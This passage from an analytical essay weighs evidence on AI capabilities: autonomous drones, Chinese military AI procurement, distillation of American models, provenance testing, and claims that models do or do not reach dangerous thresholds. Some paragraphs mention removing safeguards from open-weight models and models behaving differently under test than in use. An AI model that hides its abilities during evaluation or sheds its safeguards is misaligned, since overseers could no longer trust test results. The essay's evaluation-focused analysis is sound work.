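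The processor shows that a drone could run image-recognition software, but not whether it did so or for what purpose. Nvidia sells versions of the Jetson Orin to students and startups, starting at $249. UNITED24 Media's *Ukrainian intelligence reveals specifications of Russia's AI-powered V2U strike drone* reports that the V2U, one of the other weapons, can search for targets by itself, but operators can also fly it by hand over a mobile-phone connection. The marks on a module are more useful for tracing supplies. The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* notes that the module in a Russian cruise missile dated from March 2025, so it reached Russia despite the export restrictions already in force.

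The best-documented case is an attack on the southern Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia on 6 July 2026. A Molniya, a cheap fixed-wing drone, exploded near a gas station and killed three people. It had flown in a group of about six, none of which emitted radio signals. Investigators who examined the wreckage of this drone and others found cameras and Jetson Orin computers but no antennas for contact with an operator. They also read the unencrypted stored data, which included pictures of the terrain and code that, they said, showed which kinds of object the drone had been trained to attack, such as propane tanks.

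The missing antenna and the radio silence are good evidence that nobody was steering. Some drones in Ukraine receive commands through a long fibre-optic cable and also need no antenna, but they carry a spool that investigators would expect to find. A more serious alternative is a drone that flies itself to a point an operator fixed before launch. It would also be radio-silent and have a camera, a computer and terrain pictures. But it would not need a list of target types, so the code is the most important clue.

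Suppose investigators begin with a 60 percent chance that an operator was steering the drone, a 30 percent chance that it was flying to a fixed point and a 10 percent chance that it was choosing its own target. If the silence and the missing antenna rule out an operator, the chance that it was choosing its own target rises only to 10/(10 + 30), or 25 percent. If the list of target types is 15 times as likely to be found in a drone that chooses its own target as in one flying to a fixed point, the odds then rise from 1:3 to 15:3, which is a probability of about 83 percent.

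This result depends on the accuracy of Ukrainian officials' and experts' description of the code. Outsiders have checked the hardware in two other drones, where reporters photographed the modules and Nvidia confirmed that they were Jetson Orins. Meduza notes that the New York Times did not show the wreckage of the drone that killed the three people. Independent experts could test the software from an intact drone by running it on pictures of tanks, trucks and houses.

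The drone's behaviour adds little evidence, because the drone hit an apartment building before it reached the gas station. Behaviour over many attacks could be better evidence. Defenders in Zaporizhzhia have put plastic sheets at odd angles around propane tanks to confuse image recognition. If drones missed the covered tanks more often than the bare ones, this would suggest that they were recognising tanks, since the sheets would not affect a drone flying to a fixed point.

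Even if all the claims about this attack are correct, human operators still sent the drone towards that gas station. Its software was supposed to pick the exact aim point.

### What a military asks to buy

Outsiders seldom get to take apart a Chinese military drone, so they look at what China's People's Liberation Army tries to buy. *China's Military AI Wish List* (Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul, 2026) examines more than 9,000 public requests for AI-related goods and services from 2023 and 2024. One was for a system that could control more than 80 aircraft at once over distances of more than 200 miles. Others were for ways to detect American ships and submarines, or to make and detect fake videos.

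These requests are good evidence of what the army wants but poor evidence of what it has, since a request suggests that the buyer did not yet have a satisfactory version. Probasco and colleagues say the documents do not show whether any supplier produced a working system. Many of the budgets were small and the deadlines only three to six months away, which suggests that the projects were experiments. The researchers found no requests for major weapons.

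The figure of 9,000 counts documents that the researchers selected with keywords and a language model, not AI weapons. Their definition of "AI-related" covers data labelling, virtual reality and factory robots. The original notices are no longer online, so other researchers cannot easily check the quotations.

Contract awards are stronger evidence, because they show that the army chose a supplier. CSET's *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion* found 2,857 AI-related awards from the same two years, won by 1,560 organisations. But an award does not show that the winner delivered anything useful.

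Two committees of the US House of Representatives used the same kind of evidence in November 2026. IANS's *China's military sought DeepSeek for cyber drills* (2026) describes a military notice they had found, which specified a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek to support "intelligent attack" on a cyber range, where staff practise on computer systems. The notice is clear about the purpose, but the committees did not identify any real operation in which the army had used DeepSeek. They also had "moderate confidence" that a channel existed between a military cyber unit and the AI company Zhipu, because people associated with the unit had visited its headquarters several times. The visits suggest a relationship, but the committees did not report what the visitors discussed.

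### When one model resembles another

Baptista (2026) reports in *Chinese military researchers tap US AI models to train defense systems* that Chinese researchers have used American AI models to train defence systems through a technique called distillation. A developer sends a strong model many questions, collects the answers and trains another model to produce similar ones. Companies often do this with their own models to make cheaper versions, but American developers forbid competitors from doing it with theirs.

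An accusation of distillation raises the same difficulty as the North Korean rocket engine, because two products can be alike without one having come from the other. In December 2024, users noticed that DeepSeek's V3 model sometimes identified itself as ChatGPT, OpenAI's chatbot. By then people had been posting ChatGPT's answers on the web for two years, so any developer that trained a model on recent web pages might have got the same result without sending OpenAI any questions. Similar answers to mathematics problems are weaker evidence still, because good models should agree on the right answer.

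*Independence Tests for Language Models* (Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) describes a test for whether two models are related, based on their weights, the internal numbers that training adjusts. Weights start at random values, and two models that began with the same values stay detectably similar. Among 210 pairs of public models, the test identified every related pair. It could expose a company that had renamed somebody else's published model, but it would miss distillation, which copies a model's answers but not its weights.

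Other tests need only a model's answers. Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena (2025), in *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models*, compared how often a model agreed with its suspected parent and how often it agreed with unrelated models. Across more than 600 models, the test was right 90 to 95 percent of the time when it identified a parent, and it found 80 to 90 percent of the models that were derived from another. But the derived models were adapted copies of small models. The test's identifications would also be correct less often if fewer of the suspected models were derived, just as most countries showing a suspicious sign may have no weapons programme if few countries have one.

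*Who Taught You That?* (Wadhwa, Shaib and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a distilled model can be traced to its teacher model. Shared phrases did not reliably identify the teacher, but distilled models tended to pick up their teacher's grammatical patterns. The researchers chose from a known list of possible teachers, so, as with Libya's uranium, the answer can be trusted only if the real teacher is on the list.

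A deliberate mark would be much stronger evidence. A developer can watermark a model's answers by using a secret key to make certain word choices slightly more common. *Watermarking Makes Language Models Radioactive* (Sander, Fernandez and colleagues, 2024) reports that a model trained on such answers picks up some of the pattern. With access to the model's weights, the researchers could detect this even when only 5 percent of the training text was watermarked, with less than a 1 in 100,000 chance of a false alarm. The pattern is very unlikely to arise by accident, which makes it similar to the exact throat diameter of the Nodong's nozzle, a detail nobody had a technical reason to copy.

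### Evidence that someone copied the answers

The public accusations rely much more on records of who asked the questions. OpenAI already suspected DeepSeek in early 2025 (Moon, 2026, *US authorities accuse Chinese AI companies of industrial-scale campaigns*). It took the matter to the House Select Committee on China in February 2026, according to Just Security.

Later that month, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accused three Chinese developers of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude models. It attributed over 13 million of the exchanges to MiniMax, over 3.4 million to Moonshot and over 150,000 to DeepSeek.

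Anthropic said it had high confidence in these attributions. It had matched internet addresses and technical details of the requests, some of which fitted the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. Accounts linked to DeepSeek shared payment methods and sent requests in coordinated patterns. Like a shipping record in an arms case, this evidence concerns the transfer rather than the resemblance. Tens of thousands of near-identical prompts about one narrow skill are also hard to explain as ordinary use. MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to a new Claude model within 24 hours of its release, but this is weaker evidence because many honest customers also switch quickly.

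The company has not published the logs, so outsiders cannot check the matches. It competes with the firms it accuses, and it used the accusation to argue for restrictions on chip exports to China. The evidence also bears mainly on whether the firms collected the answers, not on how much those answers improved their models.

DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges, for example, would total 300 million tokens (words or parts of words) if each contained 2,000. DeepSeek reported training V3 on 14.8 trillion tokens, so the exchanges would equal about 0.002 percent of that. They could still have mattered in the last stage of training, where developers use far fewer examples. DeepSeek reported using about 800,000 examples in that stage for its R1 model. The number of exchanges is therefore consistent with either a small or a large effect.

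On 8 September 2026 the National Security Agency, the FBI and the US cybersecurity agency accused six Chinese companies of copying from American AI models, adding Alibaba, StepFun and Z.AI (another name for Zhipu) to the three Anthropic had accused. The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* describes an unusually specific list of which models each company was accused of copying from. The three agencies' agreement is weaker evidence if they relied on logs from the same American companies, as they may well have done. They wrote that the campaigns ran "likely with Chinese government awareness". If they used "likely" as US intelligence analysts do, they saw a 55 to 80 percent chance that the government knew. The phrase does not mean that the government ordered the campaigns.

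None of the six companies had responded when the accusation appeared (Shepard, 2026, *Alibaba, DeepSeek have 'systematically' siphoned AI models, says US*). China's foreign ministry told Washington to stop making "unfounded accusations or smears" and credited China's progress to the country's own efforts (AP, *China hits back at US claims of 'malicious' AI distillation*). The ministry did not explain the accounts or the traffic. Distillation also happens outside China, and Moon mentions an admission by Elon Musk about his American company xAI. The published evidence makes large-scale copying of answers likely, but it helps little in judging how good the resulting models are.

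US officials have disagreed about how close Chinese models are to American ones. In April 2026 the White House science adviser wrote that copies of American models did not match the full capabilities of the originals, according to the Washington Examiner's *China is conducting industrial-scale espionage to steal US AI technology* (2026). In November the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the Select Committee on China reported that Chinese models were no longer safely six months behind in some areas, particularly cybersecurity. They relied partly on an American developer's finding that Zhipu's newest model could build complete tools for breaking into computers about as well as Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had considered too dangerous for general release five months earlier. Zhipu publishes the model's weights, so other laboratories can download it and test its abilities, regardless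 of where they came from.

### Proofs from a model nobody else can use

Outsiders can sometimes examine an unreleased model's output. On 6 October 2026 OpenAI published 722 mathematics manuscripts from a model it had not released (OpenAI, 2026, *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*). A mathematician can check a proof without knowing anything about the model that produced it. Many of the manuscripts came with versions in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step, though people still have to confirm that the Lean theorem matches the one stated in the manuscript. OpenAI warned that results without a Lean version could contain errors.

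Each correct new proof is strong evidence that the system could produce it at least once. The main alternative, that human mathematicians secretly wrote hundreds of papers for OpenAI, is very unlikely. It is less clear how much help the model had. People may have chosen promising problems, corrected wrong turns or used enormous amounts of computing time, and a finished proof would not show this.

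A collection of successes also cannot show how often the model fails. If OpenAI tried 1,000 problems and published 722 correct results, the model succeeded 72 percent of the time. If it tried 100,000, the rate was 0.7 percent. Either rate would be remarkable, but the difference would matter a great deal to someone who wanted the model to solve a particular problem. The manuscripts are even weaker evidence about skills such as breaking into computers, which OpenAI would have little reason to publicize.

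### What a failed test shows

A model that passes a test has the ability under the test's conditions, provided it had not seen the answers in training. A model may fail because it lacks the ability, or because the testers gave it poor instructions, too little time or the wrong tools. The effort to bring out a system's best performance is called elicitation. When elicitation is poor, a failed test is only weak evidence that the ability is absent, just as finding no missile sites is weak evidence that there are none when photographic coverage is poor.

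One example is ARC-AGI-3, a set of small interactive games without instructions, so a player has to work out the rules by experimenting. On 3 September 2026 ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the test, published two scores for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026, *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*). The scores differed because ARC Prize used two harnesses, the software that passes information to the model and carries out its moves. Astra scored 62.7 percent with the standard harness, which works the same way for every company's model, and 99.9 percent with one that used OpenAI's own features for managing what the model keeps in its working memory.

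Someone who saw only the lower score could easily have concluded that the model couldn't do much of the test. But the model achieved the higher score with the help of extra software. ARC Prize sensibly treats the standard result as the fair one for comparing models, since otherwise a company could win by writing better software around a weaker model. The best score is the better guide to what a hostile user could achieve, because that user can also write supporting software.

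The number of attempts also matters. If a model can break into a certain system on 2 percent of its attempts, ten attempts will all fail 82 percent of the time, but 200 will all fail less than 2 percent of the time. If *n* independent attempts all fail, the true success rate could still plausibly be as high as about 3/*n*. After 100 failures, that is 3 percent, which may be enough for an attacker who can try thousands of times and needs only one success. Repeating a test with the same unsuitable harness does not help, however, because the harness can hide the capability every time.

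The public version of a model is also hard for outsiders to assess because its developer has usually trained it to refuse dangerous requests. A refusal shows that the safeguard worked that time, but it is almost no evidence of whether the model could have done the task. If the weights are published, testers can remove the safeguards first, which the House Homeland Security Committee estimates would cost a few thousand dollars for Zhipu's model. A model may also behave differently in tests than in ordinary use.

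### Who has to prove what

Developers know more about their models than outsiders do, but they too must decide how strong the evidence must be before they announce that a model has or lacks an ability. Three statements from 2026 apply different standards.

On 7 August OpenAI said it "cannot rule out" that Astra, then unreleased, had reached the Critical level for cybersecurity. OpenAI's 2025 framework reserved that level for models that could, for example, find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help. The August statement would be true even if the chance that Astra had reached this level were only 5 percent, as long as tests had not excluded it, so it does not claim that Astra had. Under this standard, anyone who wants to treat the model as less dangerous must show that it is. That is reasonable when the result is extra precautions, because a false alarm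 then does much less harm than a missed danger.

On 1 September OpenAI went further and designated Astra its first model at the Critical level (OpenAI, 2026, *Path to Astra*). This is a claim of presence, so the burden of proof shifts to OpenAI. OpenAI had a reason not to exaggerate, because it lost some customers by limiting access to Astra's full cyber abilities. But calling a model dangerously capable is also a form of advertising. The designation therefore needs evidence that others can examine, even though publishing working attacks would be irresponsible.

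Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September. In the model's system card, the document in which a developer reports its safety tests, the company concluded that Opus 5.5 had not reached the higher of its thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, which concerns help with novel weapons. This is a claim of absence, so Anthropic has to show that its testers tried hard enough to have found the ability if it were there. The company also benefits from this conclusion, because a model below the threshold needs fewer safeguards.

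A model's abilities are harder to show for weapons than for computer attacks. A tester can let a model attack a practice network and see whether it gets in, but nobody can responsibly test whether it helps someone make a new pathogen. Testers instead use substitutes, such as difficult laboratory questions and experts' opinions of the model's plans. If a model does badly on these after testers have tried seriously to draw out its abilities, that is decent evidence that it is below the threshold. If it does well, the result is ambiguous, because answering questions about laboratory work is easier than doing it. The developer can then say either that it cannot rule the ability out or that the model did not reach the threshold, and two companies with the same results could choose differently.

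Outsiders can ask which test results would have led Anthropic to the opposite conclusion, and whether the testers used a version without safeguards. They can't repeat those tests on the public model, so how much they should trust the finding depends on the details Anthropic publishes and on whether it gives independent testers the same access as its own staff.
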